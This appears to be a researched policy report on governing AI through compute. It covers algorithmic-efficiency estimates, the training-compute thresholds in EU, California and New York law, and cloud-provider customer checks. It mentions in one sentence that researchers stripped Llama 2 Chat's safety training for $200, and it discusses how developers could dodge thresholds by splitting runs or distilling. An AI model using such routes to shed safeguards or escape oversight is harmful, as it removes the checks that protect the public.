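The results vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold yearly reduction, the same as the estimates given earlier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold, but its results for different families of models range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's informal review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold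 and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, has the highest central estimate of the four.

The estimates differ so much because researchers have few models to compare and often have to guess how much compute went into them. Most studies also fail to capture improvements in the training that follows the base model. But the choice of rate matters greatly for policy. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and governments prohibit training runs above 10^25 FLOP. The next table shows how long the limit would keep developers from building such a model, and how many H100s they would need after two years to train it in 100 days at 40% of peak speed.

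| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after two years | H100s needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 years 4 months | 2.5 × 10^25 | 7,200 |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 10^24 | 290 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 | 8 |

At the start, a developer would need about 29,000 H100s. If that number fell tenfold each year, 290 would be enough after two years, and a mid-sized company could rent those. The government could keep lowering the limit, but the limit would then cover more and more harmless projects. Barnett expects that a limit meant to last more than a few months would also need restrictions on AI research, which would be hard to enforce because researchers can move abroad. He thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were ever enough to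 train a dangerous model.

The table may overstate how quickly small developers catch up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, in a run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient in one of 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If other improvements also work best at large scale, developers with few chips gain less from them than the averages suggest. However, the study's experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and it extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger.

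Some of the measured progress also depends on someone first training a larger model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it was trained from, with about 3% of that model's training compute. Researchers also need compute to find better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that restricting compute may therefore slow the algorithmic progress that undermines the restriction.

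Some dangerous models may never need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. Existing models are also cheap to modify. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

### The largest clusters gain too

The main reply comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, which separates two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that everyone can get more from the same budget, so the companies with the largest budgets should continue to reach new capabilities first.

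Suppose a leading developer trains with 10^26 FLOP and a smaller one with 10^24, and better algorithms cut the compute both need for a given level of performance tenfold each year. After two years, the smaller developer can match the leader's original model without buying more chips. But if the leader's training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has at the frontier, the leader will by then be training with 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 2,500 times the smaller developer's compute, up from 100 times.

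Whether this reply is convincing depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger comes from being the most capable model in the world, governments can keep watching the few companies with the largest clusters. But if it comes from a fixed ability, such as helping someone design a pathogen, a model with that ability stays dangerous even after the leaders have built better ones. Pilz and colleagues accept that dangerous abilities will spread, but argue that overseeing the largest developers gives society time to prepare, for instance by using the best models to find and fix software flaws before attackers have similar models. They warn that this may not work in biology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

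The time to prepare may be less than a year, if Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly capabilities spread still holds. If the leading developer publishes its model's weights, others can use the model without training their own.

### Dangers and safeguards

Sastry and colleagues write at length about how compute governance could do harm. Reports from cloud companies could reveal what a business is researching or expose personal information. A regulator that collected these reports from every frontier developer would know a great deal about the state of the technology and be an obvious target for spies.

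Officials could also use their control over chips to suppress dissent or favour politically connected companies, and large companies could try to influence the regulator for their own benefit. The technical safeguards can create risks too. If a regulator can switch off chips remotely, a hacker might be able to as well. Requiring several parties to approve a large training run prevents any one of them from acting alone, but it also lets each of them block a beneficial project.

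The paper also describes likely economic costs. It attributes much of the growth of digital technology to people not needing permission to use computers. A rule that covers only the largest users today could cover much of the AI industry later, as ordinary projects use more compute. Cutting countries off from chips also encourages them to build their own supply chains, which would make the chip industry less concentrated and harder to govern.

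They propose five safeguards. Governments should exempt small-scale computing and chips not meant for AI, and collect as little private information as possible. They should use compute controls only where prevention is justified because the damage would be too great to compensate afterwards. They should review the rules at least once a year. The law should limit what regulators can demand and provide for public consultation, whistleblower protection and appeals to the courts.

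The exemption for small users would cover most people. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips were fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all the chips made in 2022. Academics with four GPUs would also be far below a limit of 10^26 FLOP. But as algorithms improve, exempt users can reach more of the dangerous capabilities, so a government cannot keep the exemption generous and still control a given capability. Sastry and colleagues accept this, and recommend using the large clusters that governments can oversee to develop defences against misuse of small ones.

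### Regulating uses or companies instead

Critics of compute governance, such as Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard, worry about its effects on privacy and the concentration of power. One alternative is to regulate what people do with AI, as in most industries, where governments ban the sale of substandard products and courts hold manufacturers liable for the harm their products cause. A law against using AI for fraud does not go out of date when algorithms improve, and it applies equally to a model trained on four chips and one trained on 100,000. It also leaves people free to develop a technology whose uses are mostly harmless.

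Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate uses as well, but doubt that this would be enough for the most severe risks. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, according to Barnett, but running one copy takes only a few, so regulators could not find every user of a model whose weights had leaked. Fines would not deter criminals or hostile governments, and one user can cause enormous harm, for example by spreading the design of a pathogen. Rules about sales to customers would also not cover a model that a company used only internally, though the company could lose control of it.

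If one accepts that AI could cause catastrophes, this is a good argument for using compute controls to prevent them. The argument is weak for problems like hiring discrimination or misleading advertising, where courts can identify who is responsible and order compensation.

Governments can also regulate companies instead of individual models. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they have offices, executives and bank accounts. A company's duties would then not depend on the size of one training run, so OpenAI would have the same duties for GPT-5 as for GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run used less compute. But a regulator has to know which companies to cover and whether their reports are accurate. Barnett argues that governments still have to monitor the chips if they want strong assurance or need to convince rivals that they are keeping an agreement. He considers monitoring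 less useful to governments content to rely on legal liability and companies' own safety reports.

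## How laws use training-compute thresholds

The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. They do not limit how much compute a developer may use. Before a large training run, the developer estimates how many operations it will take and compares the total with the law's compute threshold. A developer above the threshold may have to test the model for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan or report accidents. In the EU, it also has to notify the regulator.

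The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York use 10^26. A training run at the EU's threshold costs roughly $10 million to $21 million in chip time, and one at the two states' threshold costs ten times as much.

### The EU's two numbers

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. The Act gives no simple test for identifying these models, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide one. A model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from a written prompt. The guidelines explain how the Commission will enforce the Act, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

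The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because that is the typical training compute for a model with a billion parameters and a lot of training data. The eight models it examined took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It had first proposed a lower threshold, but raised it because some of the original examples were academic models that nobody sold. Even the higher threshold costs only about $100,000 to $210,000 to reach. A start-up that used its whole 50,000 GPU-hour allocation on a European supercomputer would come close to it.

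The compute threshold is only an indicator that a model is general-purpose. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they made the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties.

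Developers have much heavier duties above the second threshold, 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It classifies such a model as having systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. Open-source developers are not exempt from these duties.

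### Estimating and notifying

Developers book chips well in advance, so the European Commission expects them to estimate their total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. They report the figure to two significant digits and explain how they calculated it. Developers with a lower estimate must keep tracking their compute use and notify the Commission if they later expect to exceed the threshold.

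They can use the rule of six operations per parameter per token, or calculate the total from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak achieved

For 10,000 H100s running for 30 days at 40% of their peak, this gives 10^4 × (2.59 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4, or about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer would have to notify the Commission. At 38% of peak, the same run would use 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold.

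The guidelines accept estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 operations could use slightly more than 10^25. They also count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't lower a developer's total, even though the 8-bit run would take less time.

### What counts towards the total

The Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private training data. The next table shows a model with 100 billion parameters whose pre-training compute is well below the threshold.

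| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 12 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^11 × 1.2 × 10^13 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Generating 10 trillion tokens of practice problems and solutions | 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Training on the best 1 trillion of those tokens | 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 | 0.6 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning with 2 trillion generated tokens | 8 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
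| Total | | 1.14 × 10^25 |

The developer discarded nine tenths of the generated problems but still has to count them, because it needed the whole set to find the best ones. Without the discarded tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24, below the threshold. Developers do not have to count compute used to generate publicly accessible data. If this developer published all ten trillion tokens, its total would fall to 9.4 × 10^24.

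Developers can also leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and research that helped only by adding to their staff's knowledge. These exclusions are large, since most of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute went to work other than final training runs.

The most important exclusion applies to distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. The compute used to train the model that produced the output doesn't count. Suppose a developer trains a 20-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of which were generated by a 400-billion-parameter model. Training the small model takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and generating the trillion tokens takes another 8 × 10^23. The total is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, though the small model may have learned a good deal of what the large one can do.

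The Commission excluded the compute used to train the teacher model. If that compute counted, a university could cross the threshold by training a tiny model on private answers from a large one.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so the Commission had to decide when doing so makes a company responsible for the result. The threshold in its guidelines is a third of the compute used to train the original model. For Llama 3.1-405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens. A firm that trains the model on 100 million tokens of its own documents uses about 50,000 times less compute than that.

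Companies that can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute use a third of the legal threshold as the cutoff instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. A company whose changes use more compute than the cutoff takes on the duties of a developer, but has to document only those changes. If the original model had systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and manage the risks of the new version.

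A third is a high threshold. Epoch AI assumes that turning base models into OpenAI's early reasoning models took between 1% and 30% of the original compute. Another company that used the same share of compute to improve an open model would have stayed below the threshold. The rule can also leave a gap when the original model took just under 10^25 FLOP to train. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the finished model has taken 1.1 × 10^25. But the second company added only 22%, so on a plain reading neither has to notify the Commission.

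No such threshold applies when a developer modifies its own model. Everything the developer builds on one large pre-training run counts as the same model, and compute used after release is added to that model's total.

### Exceptions above and below the threshold

Developers can argue that their model does not have systemic risk even though it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. They have to supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast test results, and their duties continue while the Commission decides. They can't rely on safeguards such as filters, because someone still has to check the filters on a dangerous model, even if they are good.

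A developer's best argument for an exemption is that its model is no longer close to the state of the art. The Act compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models, and the guidelines confirm that this standard rises over time, while the threshold stays the same. GPT-4, which took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, was among the most advanced models in 2023. A developer that releases an equally capable model today could reasonably ask for an exemption.

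The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, test results and number of users, among other things. This lets it deal with a very capable distilled model, but it has to find the model first, because a developer below the threshold has no duty to notify the Commission.

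### Enforcement of an unchanged number

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that earned about $17 billion every quarter, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also demand documents, test models itself and order developers to withdraw them. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

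The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some requests covered safety, security and outside testing, and that the recipients included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began.

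The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and its *General FAQ* states that the Commission must do so when technology requires it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

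An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. The same note put off work on the criteria for systemic risk, though that work might have made the Commission less dependent on compute. By April the Commission still had not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The amendments to the Act that took effect in July postponed other duties but left those for general-purpose models in place. In September, Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) still listed 10^25 FLOP as the threshold in force, and no change has been reported since.

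### California, New York and the revoked federal order

The United States had a federal threshold before any state did. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government and share their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. The order also covered owners of clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP/s, about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

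California then adopted the same threshold in SB 53, a frontier AI law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Its strictest duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and later amendments made it similar to California's law.

| Rule | Threshold | Who has the full duties | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
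|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Any developer offering the model in the EU | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
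| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biology) | Any developer | Report training plans, security measures and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |

California counts the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. The statute has no detailed list like the Commission's, so it doesn't settle whether discarded training data counts. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes to the legislature.

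The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The 20-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would have cost roughly $2 million to $4 million, so this rule would not have covered it either.

Congress could override both state laws, but the Senate rejected a broad ban on state AI rules by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). In December 2025 President Trump instead ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and threatened to withhold funds from states that had them. Governors and members of both parties questioned whether he had the legal power to do this (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). An executive order does not repeal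 a state law, so the states' thresholds remained.

A bipartisan House draft bill of June 2026 would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI, which would probably have suspended most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In return, the largest developers would have had federal duties, including an independent audit every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

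Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November, and one of the draft's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, is reworking a related bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. California and New York could then keep any stricter rules.

### How many models are above the line

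Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers. Another 22 might be above it. For six of the 33, the estimate is between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so they would fall below the threshold if the estimate were slightly too high. The list ends in mid-2025, so it understates today's number.

Epoch AI's list of 33 models also differs from the set of models that the Commission oversees. Some of the 33 were never on sale in Europe, and nearly all the others came out early enough that their providers have until August 2027 to comply. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately, but the Commission would treat them as one model if OpenAI built both on the same pre-training run.

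Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 would greatly reduce the number of models it covers. Epoch AI gives compute figures for 25 of the 33 models it lists, and only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 exceed 10^26. Both models from the French developer Mistral would fall below the threshold, which helps explain why France wanted the change.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10^26. Kumar did the work as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation where Manning works.

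Their method starts from the total compute companies use for AI, which they assume will grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 30% to 40% of it to training models that companies will release. They then divide this amount between large and small models in the same proportions as developers did from 2017 to 2023.

The growth rate is partly a judgement, because Kumar and Manning gave one source's figure of 3.4-fold growth three times the weight of another's 6.3-fold. The data cover only notable models, which makes the forecast more likely to be too low, but the forecast also includes models that will never reach the European market.

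Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. Its median for 2030 was over 200. In both forecasts, the count rises faster every year because training runs keep getting larger while the threshold stays fixed.

If the EU kept its threshold and its 36 evaluators, there would be roughly three to nine models per evaluator by the end of 2028. The work may grow more slowly than the number of models, because one company can use the same safety procedures for several models.

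### Does compute track risk?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend the approach in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They see training compute as the best first filter, since models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Developers can calculate it before training, when there is no model to test yet. The calculation takes little effort, and a cloud company's records can help confirm it. A high threshold also exempts small developers.

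Heim and Koessler would use the threshold to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Tests and other evidence, rather than the threshold, would then determine which precautions a developer has to take for each one.

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute is a poor guide to risk. Small recent models often outperform much larger old ones, and better data or training methods can add abilities with little extra compute. A threshold that looked sensible when legislators set it can soon cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Hooker would prefer thresholds that change over time, combined with other measures of risk.

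Epoch AI's estimates of training compute from test scores provide some evidence for both positions. Their average error, a factor of 2.2, is small compared with the roughly 50-fold range in the models' compute. This suggests that compute and measured ability correlate fairly well among ordinary language models of a similar age. But Epoch AI had to leave out older, less efficient models, and it did not try the method on reasoning models because their scores also depend on how much compute they use to answer. These exclusions support Hooker's doubts about comparing models from different years or of different kinds.

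Test scores are also not the same as risk. A model can do well in mathematics and be useless to someone building a weapon, while a small model trained on biological data can be useful to that person even if it does badly in mathematics. This is presumably why the Biden order set a much lower threshold for models trained on biological data.

Developers can also make models more capable in ways that total training compute does not capture. Ansari describes several that other researchers have identified, including fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones. The EU's rules address some of these methods. For instance, a developer that starts from existing weights must count the compute used to produce them, but a developer that distils an existing model need not count that model's training compute.

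A larger gap is that none of the thresholds counts inference compute, which is used to run the finished model for customers. The EU does count the compute used to generate text during training. Ansari illustrates the gap with an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers at once, but only 10^24 if it can reason for longer or make many attempts. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be below every threshold in the table, including the EU's.

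Adding inference compute to the total would not work well. A developer knows its training compute in advance, but inference depends on what each customer pays for and continues for years. A popular, harmless chatbot would eventually exceed any limit, while a dangerous model that one person ran intensively for a week might not. Testing models with ample inference compute makes more sense, because the results would show what a determined user could get out of them, but it still requires a way to choose which models to test.

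### Other ways to decide who is covered

Legislators could replace the compute threshold or combine it with other criteria. The next table applies several rules to five imaginary developers.

| Developer | EU presumption (10^25 FLOP) | California's full duties | Revenue above $500 million alone | Test for dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab, 3 × 10^26 FLOP, $20 billion revenue | Covered | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
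| New lab, 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $50 million revenue | Covered | Lighter duties only | Not covered | Probably covered |
| Firm that distils a leading model, 2 × 10^24 FLOP, $100 million revenue | Not covered unless designated | Not covered | Not covered | Possibly covered |
| Firm with an outdated model, 2 × 10^25 FLOP, $100 million revenue | Covered unless exempted | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
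| Retailer adapting an open model, 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, $50 billion revenue | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Probably not covered |

Revenue is easy to audit, and a revenue threshold spares small companies compliance costs, but revenue has little to do with what a model can do. Investors can fund a very large training run years before the developer sells anything. California therefore uses revenue only together with compute, and gives smaller developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations some basic duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

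Capability tests measure something much closer to the risk than training compute does. But a developer can run them only after training at least an early version of the model, and the results depend on how hard the testers try. The Commission admits that outside evaluators are still developing their methods, which may be inconsistent at first. Testing every model would also be a lot of work. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, about ten times as many as were above 10^25. A compute threshold can shorten the list to one that evaluators can manage, as Heim and Koessler propose.

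A relative threshold would move with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute. In their median forecast, it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, so the regulator's workload would stay about the same. Grok-3 has the largest run on Epoch AI's list, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The threshold would therefore be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and six of the 25 models with compute figures would meet or exceed it.

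Most developers keep their compute secret, so a company could not work out a relative threshold by itself. The Commission already receives developers' estimates, so it could calculate the threshold and publish a new number once a year. A bigger problem is that a relative threshold rises even when the danger comes from a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen. Better algorithms would justify lowering the threshold for such abilities, while the regulator's workload is a reason to raise it. A single threshold cannot be both lowered and raised, so a regulator that raises it needs another way to find smaller dangerous models.

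Legislators could also attach the duties to companies instead of models, for example to every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on compute for AI research and development. That total would include the experiments and unreleased models that the EU leaves out, and nobody would have to decide where one model ends and the next begins. But this approach would miss some developers that the EU's threshold covers. Z.ai spent about $216 million on such compute in roughly a year, and Epoch AI estimates that two Z.ai models exceed 10^25 FLOP.

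Regulators can concentrate on the leading companies without changing the law. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, wants the Commission to start with the few developers of the most capable models. The Commission would use the 10^25 FLOP threshold to identify developers and its own judgement to decide which to investigate first.

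## How cloud providers and data centres can report on their customers

Laws with compute thresholds rely on developers to count their own operations. A cloud company could check the count, because it knows who rents its chips, how many they use and for how long. It can also end the service at any time, whereas a government can't take back a chip that a company has already exported, as Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*.

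To fight money laundering, banks have to establish who their customers are and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim propose that the US government require the same of companies that rent out large amounts of compute.

### A know-your-customer scheme for large users

The scheme starts with a threshold, so that providers can ignore almost all of their customers. Egan and Heim suggest setting it at the compute used to train the leading models of 2023, which would be about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour and can convert hours into operations. At 40% of peak speed, a customer with 10,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about 61 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which would come after about 30 and 49 days. If the provider had not finished its checks by day 61, it would have to cut the customer off. Usually it would know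 about such a customer much earlier, because anyone who wants thousands of connected chips has to negotiate with the sales team.

The provider then establishes who the customer is. It collects documents such as proof of incorporation and a list of directors, and checks them against government registries. It also identifies the beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it, because a shell company can hide them. The customer has to explain roughly what the compute is for and whether anyone else will use it.

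The cloud provider keeps records of the customers it accepted and refused, and investigators can use these records later. It reports a customer to the government only if the customer fits a high-risk profile. Warning signs include being on a sanctions list, having close ties to a country of concern and using money from an unclear source. Another is requesting far more compute than the best current models need. Reporting such a request could alert the government to a large jump in capability before training begins.

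Finally, the government could order a provider to suspend a customer and fine providers that ignored the rules. Egan and Heim base their case for fines on the history of banking. American banks largely neglected their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

AI developers could split their work among several cloud companies to avoid being reported, just as some bank customers split large payments into amounts below the $10,000 reporting limit. Providers could catch this by comparing customer lists, though antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share. A cryptographic method called private set intersection would let two providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

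### Securing, recording, verifying and enforcing

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a wider role for cloud providers, covering American as well as foreign customers. Providers would act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

As securers, cloud providers protect data centres and help protect the models inside from theft. Good providers can already stop most opportunistic attackers if their customers also take precautions, but they almost certainly can't stop government-backed hackers. As record keepers, providers store information about customers and their compute use. They would normally give it to the authorities only when the law required it, for example under a warrant, although regulators might want automatic reports of very large training runs.

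Verifying takes more work, because the provider has to compare what a customer says with what the machines are doing. A developer might claim to be training several small models when it is training one large one. As enforcers, providers could refuse to start a large run until the developer proved that it had notified the government. They could also slow down a suspicious job while someone investigated it.

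### What a provider can tell without reading the work

Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies and read the privacy policies of several to find out what information they collect.

| Information | Do providers have it? | What it can show | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Who the customer is | Yes, with false details |
| Number of chips and hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly |
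| Power use and traffic between servers | Usually | Whether the work looks like training | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| Activity of the chips in each server | Some do | A closer count of operations | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| Code and data | No | Which model, dataset or safety test the customer used | Providers normally can't look |

Billing records are the hardest to fake, but they give only an upper limit on how much computing a customer used. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP takes around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed. The hardware formula in the EU's guidelines gives about 38,000 H100s.

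The provider can look at how the chips behave to learn what a customer did with them. In a large pre-training run, thousands of chips stay almost constantly busy and exchange data in regular patterns. Software that identifies AI training from such signals was 95% accurate in tests, but Heim and colleagues doubt that it would do as well in a commercial data centre, because the researchers who tested it used only a few kinds of hardware and created most of the workloads themselves.

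Even 95% accuracy could be too low for software that identifies frontier training runs. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are frontier training runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would find nine or ten of the training runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. A provider should therefore question the customer before reporting anything to a regulator.

Heim and colleagues think developers would struggle to evade the threshold by splitting a training run among providers. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above the compute used for current models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each. But a run that uses twice the threshold could be split among only three. The developer could train for a month with one provider, then move the partly trained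 model to the next. They therefore want providers to estimate both how fast a customer is using compute and how much it has used in total. A customer with enough chips to cross the threshold in three months would then attract attention even if it left after one month.

Customer checks are also harder to apply to people who only use a finished model. A company that trains a large model is easy to identify and rents chips for months, while inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes much more on users' privacy than monitoring a training run.

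### The American proposal of 2024

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed compulsory customer checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that the proposal implemented two executive orders. One, from January 2021, dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers, and the other was President Biden's 2023 AI order.

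The proposal was much broader than Egan and Heim's scheme. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including those on free trials, however little compute they used. Accounts that belonged entirely to Americans were exempt. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the details that providers would have collected, including payment sources, internet addresses and beneficial owners. Providers would have had to keep these records for at least two years after a customer closed or last used the account, and certify their procedures to the government every year. They would also have had to make foreign resellers run the same checks, and drop any that failed to fix problems within 30 days.

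A separate duty would have required providers to report any foreign customer whose work could produce a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the duty would have applied when a provider knew of such work or was aware that it was highly probable. The Commerce Department planned to define the relevant models later.

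Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and the department has apparently never issued a final rule. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still lists the proposal as under review. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order, which was the main basis for the reports on AI training. But the 2021 order relies on a national emergency over cyberattacks. The president extended that emergency in March 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), so the department could probably still introduce the identity checks. The US export rule of November 2026 also requires chip suppliers to ask whether certain foreign data centres serve Chinese customers, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote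 Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

### Reporting by data centres in Europe and Malaysia

Governments can also collect information from data centres. In the EU, sites with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power have had to report their energy use, data traffic and other statistics since 2024. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, 500 kilowatts supports about 590 H100-equivalents, so the rule covers even sites far too small for frontier training. But its purpose is environmental, and the statistics don't identify customers.

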